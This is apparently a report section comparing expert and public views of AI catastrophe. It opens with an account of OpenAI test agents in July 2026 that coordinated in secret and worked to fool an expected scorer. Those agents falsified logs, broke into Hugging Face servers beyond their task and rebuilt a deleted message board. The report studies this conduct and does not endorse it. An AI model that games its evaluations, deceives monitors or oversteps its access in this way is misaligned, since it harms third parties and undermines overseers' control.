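In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a piece of software with a particular flaw, and told it to break in through that flaw and no other. This was unintentionally impossible for roughly a third of the programs. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents separate from one another.

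*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

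About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to check their method and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers alone would have earned full marks.

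The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and involved around 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason: 97 cited information about the scorer, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, 66 cited shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 cited helping other agents. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few let this limit what they did. One agent that refused to join called the attack malicious.

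According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Later in July, agents gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers.

The table compares these events with the steps that specialists expect of an AI system that escapes and replicates.

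| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaves its operator's control | Partly. Agents reached the internet and ran commands on outside computers, but the models themselves kept running at OpenAI |
| Obtains money or access | Access only. Agents used passwords that people had left exposed online and a server that another company's customer was renting |
| Runs copies elsewhere | No published account describes this |
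| Survives attempts to remove it | Partly. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and agents had made a new one by July 8. Agents of another model later reused access keys that earlier ones had left behind |
| Uses its position | Agents searched for information that would help them cheat in a test |

The missing third step is less reassuring than it looks, because the agents had no need to copy themselves. Specialists' accounts of replication usually start with one system that has to multiply, but OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of these agents and was paying for their computing power.

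Many of the agents stopped running at the same time early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on July 20, after an alarm the day before. A similar alarm had gone off on June 27, but staff looked into it and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The survey respondent who asked why people couldn't just shut down a dangerous AI was right that they could, but they first have to notice what it is doing.

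Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This need not contradict instrumental convergence. In that argument, survival is only a means to a goal, and many of the volunteers had little time left or expected to fail anyway. One that still had plenty of time agreed to end its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agents' effort to help one another is harder to explain, though OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, which may account for some of it.

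### How far to trust the account

The investigators had less freedom than an accident inspector would have. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators and OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attack. Because the transcripts were so long, they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The counts of motives come from this process and should be treated with caution, though OpenAI's account agrees that agents were trying to solve the tests they had been set.

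Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, raised several of these objections. One argued that the test was largely to blame because it told models to hack and then gave many of them impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues agree that the test contributed. OpenAI adds that the models lacked the safeguards it uses in products. An ordinary user's chatbot is therefore unlikely to behave this way. But the behaviour isn't confined to one test or company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also escaped their test environments to cheat.

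The investigators' interpretations go further than their report. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain influence as the company gave the AIs more work. Governments and armed forces that depended on the same systems would be affected last.

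Cotra's "50%" compares how serious the incidents are. It is not a probability, since a chain of events can be half finished and still be unlikely to reach its end. July's events provide evidence about agents' cooperation, persistence and willingness to break rules, but almost none about whether they would plan for months or deceive the staff of a company that was looking for them. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the joint investigation, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents did falsify parts of their activity logs in small trials, which the investigators found easy to spot, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra worries that the same techniques would work on people.

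A reader who replied to Cotra offered a plainer explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do so. This does little to rebut specialists who worry about loss of control, since they have argued all along that ordinary persistence is enough to cause it, without rebellion.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, a US military system that uses AI to help choose targets, had recommended the site.

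The role of AI remains in dispute because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a military record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. The headline mentions only AI, but in the summary investigators blame old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

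If that account is right, the AI system probably made a bad recommendation faster than people could check it, after the military had cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. In that case, the strike was neither misuse nor loss of control in the specialists' sense, because nobody meant to bomb a school and no AI system disobeyed anyone. The user who told Anthropic's interviewer that autonomous weapons would remove the person who has to decide to kill was worried about a different failure, since a person apparently still made that decision in Minab.

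The strike is also weak evidence about AI targeting in general, since armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. A better test would compare many strikes made with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. The increase may have had other causes, but Shabibi found no evidence that AI had made strikes safer. Since the Iran school strike, the American command responsible for the Middle East has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These checks could catch outdated records, but they could also make officers more reliant on AI.

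### Lay and expert pictures compared with events

The Hugging Face agents' behavior matches expert threat models much better than it matches popular images of AI. The agents used passwords, rented servers and messages to try to get a better score on a test. Someone who expected danger from a machine that hated people, or who dismissed the danger because machines can't hate, would not have predicted this.

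The public's broader intuition was closer to what happened. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and in July 2026 AI agents acted against their instructions and harmed a company. FrameWorks' interviewees, who thought of machine failures as glitches, were further off. OpenAI could stop the agents and tighten its security, as it would after a glitch, but until then the agents had been finding ways around obstacles.

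News reports of the incident can easily be read as science fiction. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents "built an organization" with a boss that assigned jobs, and "sacrificed their own". Both phrases have a basis in the transcripts, where agents delegated work and used the word "sacrifice". But a reader who skips the part about the scorer might picture a society of machines with human loyalties plotting against people, and would miss the specialists' explanation.

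The worst harm in this evidence is the deaths in the school strike, which looks more like the carelessness and irresponsible use that people raise in open surveys than like any of the four routes. Specialists include such strikes among the dangers of armed forces racing to adopt AI, but AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do. A benchmark can measure whether a model completes an attack in ten attempts, but not whether an officer under pressure will check the date on a satellite photograph.

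In biology, the public's assumption that AI will lead to a pandemic has the least support so far, but most virologists also expected novices with chatbots to do far better than they did in the trial. No test or incident described here came close to the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues set as one threshold for catastrophe. The experts' accounts have the advantage of being specific enough for others to find errors in them. Events so far support several of the early steps in those accounts. The later steps, in which an AI system keeps its position against determined opposition or a cyberattack kills large numbers of people, still rest mainly on argument.

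## Surveys of experts set beside surveys of the public

Experts and the public have mostly answered different questions about AI catastrophe, at different times. A few teams have given both groups the same questionnaire. Their results vary with the kind of expert surveyed and don't simply show a frightened public and calm experts.

### Eighteen harms, rated twice

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is the paired survey that comes closest to the pathways specialists model. In October 2023, 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered US voters used sliders to rate 18 harms that advanced AI might cause "in the next decade or two". They rated each harm's likelihood from 0% to 100% and its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The harms ranged from lost privacy to human extinction, and most of the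 questions described how the harm would happen. One question was how likely terrorists were to use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon and attack a large number of civilians with it.

Voters set the sliders for both likelihood and impact higher than the researchers did. In the regression comparing the groups, the coefficient for voters was 0.306 on likelihood and 0.649 on impact, so the groups differed about twice as much over how bad these harms would be as over how likely they were. The type of model Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe normally measures effects in log-odds. On that scale, where a typical researcher set a slider to 50, a typical voter would have set it to about 58 for likelihood and 66 for impact.

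Voters and researchers largely agreed on how the harms ranked. Both thought existential harms were far less likely than economic or ethical ones, but far worse if they happened. Estimates of likelihood differed almost five times as much between those kinds of harm as between the two groups.

Three of the 18 questions concerned misuse: terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, terrorists with autonomous drones or cyberweapons, and major cyberattacks on civilian targets. Voters generally gave higher ratings than the researchers, but the gap in rated impact was especially large for these three. Voters also thought them somewhat more likely than the researchers did, though chance could more easily explain that result. Polls that list AI and pandemics as separate dangers can't show whether people take AI-assisted biological weapons seriously. These ratings suggest that voters do once someone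 describes the weapons to them, and more so than many people who build AI systems, so the idea seems unfamiliar to the public rather than implausible.

None of the survey's 18 questions mentions self-copying or resource acquisition. The closest one describes an AI that "overtakes existing global governments", and the question about extinction gives no mechanism.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open which group is closer to the truth. Researchers may play down dangers that their own work helps to create, and terrorism alarms people easily. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest that people who disagree about likelihood need to compare their ideas of what would cause the harm, while those who disagree about impact need to compare their ideas of what would follow from it.

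### How each group links the dangers

Correlations between ratings give a rough idea of which dangers people connect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put two harms in the same cluster if their ratings had a correlation above 0.5. Researchers and voters both linked the impacts of the misuse scenarios with one another, and both linked an AI takeover of government with the collapse of civilisation and with extinction. The correlation between takeover and collapse was 0.81 among researchers and 0.74 among voters.

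Voters and researchers differed over cyberattacks and war. Voters who expected a cyberattack to do great damage also expected great damage from a financial meltdown. Researchers made no such link, but they did connect both war between great powers and the spread of authoritarian rule with collapse and extinction. In their likelihood ratings, voters also tied financial meltdown to both misuse and the collapse of civilisation. They seem to imagine hackers crashing the economy and society then falling apart. In specialists' accounts, a catastrophic cyberattack usually disrupts power, water and hospitals, and people die because they lose these services.

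The clusters don't show that anybody has a chain of events in mind, because ratings can be correlated for other reasons. Some people rate every harm high and others rate every harm low, and that alone would make the ratings correlate. Voters probably differ from one another in this habit more than machine-learning researchers do, which could explain why voters have more clusters. The cut-off also adds noise. With 118 researchers, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily appear as anything from 0.35 to 0.62, so some correlations will have fallen above or below the cut-off by chance.

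Both samples are also small and selective. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences and offered a $50 gift card for a ten-minute survey, but only about 1.5% finished it. Those who did had an average age of 32, and most were men. The 396 voters came from an online panel, and their answers, once weighted to match the electorate, provide about as much information as a random sample of 140.

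### Criminals, control and extinction in Germany

Brauner and colleagues found that experts thought AI's possible effects more likely than the public did. This appears to contradict the American result, but the study's 71 scenarios include many welcome or ordinary developments, such as better health and AI that drives cars. The public gave higher ratings than experts to the most extreme outcomes, such as the destruction of humanity, as voters did in the American survey.

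Participants said whether each development would happen within ten years, on a six-point scale that Brauner and colleagues converted to run from −100 ("will not happen") to +100. A score of zero is the middle of the scale and doesn't mean a 50% probability. The table shows the average answers for five scenarios that relate to the pathways in expert threat models.

| Within ten years | Experts | Public |
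|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 |
| AI determines warfare | +40 | +24 |
| AI can recreate itself | +12 | +21 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so roughly 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. With so few experts, a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance, so only the last two rows show clear disagreements. The public tended to think AI would escape human control within ten years, while experts tended to think it would not.

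On average, the public expected AI to escape control but not to destroy humanity. Specialists also distinguish loss of control from extinction.

"Can recreate itself" is the closest scenario in these surveys to autonomous replication, and both groups leaned slightly towards expecting it. However, participants saw only those few words and could have taken them to mean that AI will repair itself or design its successor. A scenario that described AI copying itself onto rented servers might have produced quite different answers.

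Participants also rated how risky each development would be for them personally. Both groups gave misuse by criminals a higher score than the destruction of humanity (68 against 42 among the public, 78 against 31 among experts). Few people can think criminal misuse would be worse for them than the end of humanity, so participants probably allowed for how unlikely they thought extinction was. A question about "risk" therefore mixes likelihood with severity, and a low score from experts may mean that they think a scenario would be harmless or that they don't expect it to happen. The two sliders in the American survey avoid this problem.

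The experts were also a convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues recruited them partly through their own professional networks, and 77 of the 119 worked in Germany. Eleven of the experts reported only basic knowledge of AI.

### An optimism gap

The gap between experts and the public is widest when researchers ask about AI in general. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts had presented or published at one of 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about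 AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

The groups were much closer on particular harms. Among the public, 66% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 70% of experts, and 55% of each group said the same about biased decisions. Most people in both groups also worried that the government would regulate AI too little. The public was much more worried than experts about job losses (56% to 25%), but experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% to 33%).

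*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares some answers from the University College London survey of AI researchers with official polling of the British public from 2023. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed about benefits, with 36% of the public but less than 1% of researchers thinking AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers worked in more than 90 countries, though those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

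O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Much of the calm that experts show in polls therefore seems to be hope, which can exist alongside a good deal of worry. Asking whether someone is "more concerned than excited" will separate the two groups even if they agree about every danger.

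McClain and colleagues did not include catastrophe among the harms they compared, so their figures bear on it only indirectly. They do show how much an average for "experts" depends on who is sampled. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The women's figure was closer to the general public's 17% than to the men's. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Pew could not weight the expert sample because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. A sample with more women or more academics would have given answers closer to the public's.

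### A disaster that experts expect more than the public does

In the newest paired survey, experts thought a major AI disaster was more likely than the public did, reversing the usual order. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects numerical forecasts from experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduces the project, the experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. In May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public.

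The death threshold is low for a catastrophe. The school strike in Minab killed three times that many people, although AI's role in it is still disputed. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. An error in a water or power system is close to the "glitch" that ordinary people imagine when they think of AI going wrong, so for a disaster on this scale, the public's picture matches one of the experts' leading candidates.

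The public thinks extinction likelier than experts do and a smaller disaster less likely. This may be partly because people who are unsure of a probability tend to answer near the middle of the scale, which overstates very unlikely events and understates likely ones. In Brauner and colleagues' data, the public's average answers for the 71 scenarios fell in a narrower range than the experts'. American voters gave higher probabilities than the researchers most clearly for existential harms, which both groups thought the least likely. The institute's public panel gave a lower probability than the experts did for an event that the experts thought more likely than not.

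If so, some of the gap over extinction is weak evidence about anyone's mental model of AI. But the habit only pulls answers towards the middle, so it can't explain why the German public's average expectation that AI will escape control fell on the opposite side of the middle from the experts'. Nor does it explain why voters rated nearly every harm as more damaging than experts did. The institute's public panel is also unusual because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, reweighted to resemble the country.

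The experts' estimates for a much larger disaster depended on how fast they assumed AI would improve. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, those figures rose to 5% and 10%. In that faster scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI, compared with 30% in the slower one.

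The forecasters' written explanations show that they disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, while others treated the main non-AI routes as separate dangers.

### What AI researchers raise unprompted

AI researchers answer open questions about their worries much as the public does. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers and received 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They gave each answer up to three labels by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) gave answers labelled as existential risk.

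The 3.4% leaves out some closely related worries. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, and the disempowerment of humans for 1.0%. Together, the three labels cover at most 8.4% of answers. Among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, 6.7% raised existential risk, under a definition that included AI beyond human control. Those users could raise several worries, while the surveyed researchers had to choose one. But the comparison offers no sign that people who study AI think of catastrophe more readily than people who use it.

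Researchers also don't say much more than the public about how harm would happen. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the team, notes in a commentary for Responsible AI UK that few of the people who feared misuse described a specific use, so their answers left unclear who would act, with what intention and to what end. One researcher's answer, that AI was "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", could have come from any member of the public. The coders had categories for fraud, security and geopolitics, each of which covered about 1% of the answers or less, but none for biological weapons or self-copying.

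O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3.4% figure as evidence that AI safety researchers give too much attention to long-term dangers. That conclusion goes too far because the question asked for one main worry, and a researcher can take extinction seriously while naming something else. The figure does show that a "typical AI researcher" is a poor guide to what threat modellers think about.

They also criticise the 2023 survey of 2,778 authors by Grace and colleagues, the source of the 5% median for extinction. They object that it treated researchers as forecasters with special insight into the future, imposed a single framing of danger, and was run by an organisation focused on existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the sample had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected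 that junior researchers, with less email to answer, were more likely to reply.

Each survey's question biases the answers. People asked for a probability of extinction will give one even if they have never thought about it, and people asked for their single greatest worry don't report their others. Both surveys are also old. Grace and colleagues asked their questions more than two years before AI systems could finish long hacking operations without help, so the 5% is better evidence of opinion in 2023 than now.

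Researchers' concerns about AI seem to depend more on what they expect it to become than on where they work. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with human abilities across most tasks, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). The share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

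### Safety researchers and their colleagues

The divide over catastrophe looks sharper within the profession. Field asked AI professionals how strongly they agreed with a series of statements and split the results by occupation. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
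| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's respondents divided most clearly over whether people can simply shut down a dangerous AI, an idea that some members of the public also raised. Overall, 35% agreed that they can, so the idea is common among people who build AI, though specialists might take it for a layperson's mistake. Academics and industry staff were close to neutral on average, while the safety researchers rejected the idea almost unanimously.

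Every average in the column for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, though, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. They may well be typical, but a sample this small, drawn mostly from one programme, can't show that.

In Field's detailed results, 21% of experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the rest were unfamiliar with it. The abstract, however, reports that only 21% had heard of it, and this is Field's most quoted figure.

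Knowing the term also matters less than Field implies. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Although most respondents didn't know the argument that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, 51% agreed that they would. People may reach the conclusion by another route, such as analogy with animals or with fiction. Safety researchers and their colleagues differ less on the self-preservation statement than on any other in the table, and they disagree much more about whether anyone could still turn the system off.

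Field found that only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned may also be more likely to learn about it.

### Specialists who disagree with one another

Specialists in AI risk also disagree about which danger to put first. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Power centralisation followed at 23.5%, then disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share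 a common view of what is true, tied with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.6%.

The experts also rated the four leading risks almost equally severe. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, and power centralisation scored 3.47. Competitive dynamics means that companies or states release unsafe AI because they are racing one another. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation concern companies and governments more than anything an AI system would do by itself, so they are closer to the public's distrust of "evil corporations" than to the idea of a rogue machine.

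For experts too, the risks that come to mind differ from those they rate as most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. Each expert chose concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks they knew about, so Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen prominent risks outside their own field.

Expert panels can differ from one another as much as any of them differs from the public. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophe defined as harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2050. They thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance that it would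 come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by that year. The second panel's estimate was lower even though it covered every kind of AI-driven event, a lower death threshold and a slightly longer period.

Some of the difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other panel reports medians, which such answers barely move. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the average was more than three times the median. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, towards their threshold. People who study AI risk for a living may also be more pessimistic, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. A campaigner who quotes "experts" on the chance of catastrophe can therefore choose among honestly reported numbers that differ several times over.

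Experts also gave lower estimates when Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to about 12%, and the estimate for AI misalignment fell from 17% to 9%. The experts therefore thought that ordinary precautions would remove close to half of the risk in these areas. Because the question didn't specify the precautions, each expert may have pictured a different set.

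### Where the widest divide lies

No survey has used the same questions about catastrophe with the public, AI researchers and people who write threat models. Comparing all three groups requires combining separate surveys, and which groups differ most depends on the subject.

On the benefits of AI, the divide is between the public and nearly everyone who works in the field. Their expectations for the country differ by 39 points, a larger gap than almost any over a particular harm. This gap probably explains much of the impression that experts are calm and the public is frightened, but it shows little about how either group thinks a catastrophe would unfold.

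The public's views on loss of control may be closer to those of safety researchers than other AI researchers' views are. The German public leaned towards expecting it within ten years, while academics leaned the other way, and the safety researchers Field surveyed were the only professionals who firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. But the public and safety researchers may reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Safety researchers have in mind a system that works around its overseers to reach a goal, while some members of the public are thinking of legislators acting too slowly or machines with feelings.

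Threat modellers differ from both the public and other AI researchers in their accounts of the steps between AI and catastrophe. Ordinary AI researchers asked to name one worry seldom mention a catastrophe, and most of the professionals Field surveyed couldn't have explained the main argument for why an AI system might seek resources. The public's failure to mention AI systems copying themselves or using rented servers is therefore weak evidence of a misunderstanding particular to laypeople. A typical author at a machine-learning conference, asked how an AI-assisted pandemic would happen, might leave out the same intermediate steps as a layperson.

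That last divide could be shrinking. Nearly all of the AI researchers' survey answers date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before the heads of leading companies called for slower development. The public has become more worried since then, and researchers, who follow such news more closely than most people, may have changed their minds at least as much.

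## Popular scenarios that experts rank low

Five stories about AI catastrophe are familiar to almost everyone: humanoid robots attack people, a machine becomes conscious and turns hostile, an AI launches nuclear weapons by itself, mass unemployment causes society to collapse, and people grow so dependent on AI that they lose their skills. AI companies' safety frameworks set no thresholds for these stories as told here, and a threat modeller would object to each for a different reason. No survey has asked specialists to rate all five, so the table sorts them by specialists' published arguments.

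| Popular scenario | Step that specialists doubt | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots attack people | An AI would need robot bodies, or choose them | Fails on mechanism, though weapons that steer themselves are real |
| A machine wakes up and turns hostile | Consciousness would bring hostility, or harm would require consciousness | Fails on mechanism, though a conflict of goals needs no awakening |
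| An AI launches nuclear weapons by itself | Governments would hand over the decision, or the war would kill everyone | A possible mass catastrophe, more likely through human error, but probably not an extinction route |
| Mass unemployment | Lost wages alone would destroy society | A real harm, but not an extinction route by itself |
| Dependence and lost skills | People would fail to notice the problem and reverse it | Perhaps underrated |

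### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025 a three-person team at RAND studied how AI could cause human extinction. Project leader Michael Vermeer described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

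Vermeer expects that some people would survive a nuclear war and could rebuild, even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

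Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8 billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team concluded that a combination of engineered pathogens probably could come close to that if AI arranged to release them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they noticed, and the AI would need another way to reach them.

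The third route was hostile geoengineering. Even if AI accelerated ordinary climate change, some places would stay habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere for people to live. An AI would have to organise production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

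According to Vermeer, an AI in any of these scenarios would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after the people who maintained it were dead. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. The original hypothesis held up much better for nuclear war than for the other two routes.

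The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

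The comparison is imperfect because German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it, whereas an AI would need people or machines to enforce a surrender. But the Observatory is right that RAND's numbers cover only extinction. A permanent loss of human control is also an existential catastrophe, and the number of survivors doesn't show how likely that loss is.

### Robots that attack people

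The robot scenario starts from the sensible premise that killing people requires some physical means. Companies are building general-purpose robots for factories and homes, and a hacker, a faulty update or a scheming AI might one day make millions of them attack their owners.

Specialists doubt that a capable AI would choose to attack with humanoid robots, which are conspicuous and need charging. In their threat models, the AI acts through passwords, payments and hired people. Robots would also be slow. If factories built 4 million armed robots a year and each killed one person, killing 8 billion people would take 2,000 years. An AI that controlled enough industry to do it much faster would already have won.

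In RAND's analysis, robots matter near the end of the catastrophe. An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations, so it would need machines that could replace them. According to the Observatory, RAND's full report also lists the prevalence of "generally capable robots" as a condition for the disease scenario. The Observatory thinks an AI could hire or deceive people to do the robots' work, and one reader replied that existing drones might be good enough. Some specialists still worry about progress in robotics because it would remove an obstacle to these scenarios.

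The popular image of killer robots has also partly come true in war, though the machines aren't human-shaped. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves into a target after losing contact with the pilot. Older systems show how such weapons go wrong. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved, and Israel's Lavender system for identifying targets reportedly makes many errors. People choose to deploy these weapons and can withdraw them, so the deaths result from human decisions and mistakes rather than a machine revolt.

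A more distant worry is that robots would be too obedient. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that abuses its people too badly risks losing its own security forces. Robots would remove that limit, and a government with enough of them could stay in power against the wishes of nearly everyone. This would endanger people's freedom more than their survival.

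### A machine that wakes up

Consciousness presumably emerged in animals as their brains grew more complex, and a thoughtful layperson may expect it to emerge in machines the same way. On this view, a conscious machine would want to live, notice that people can delete it, and defend itself. Nobody can rule out that machines could become conscious, since scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

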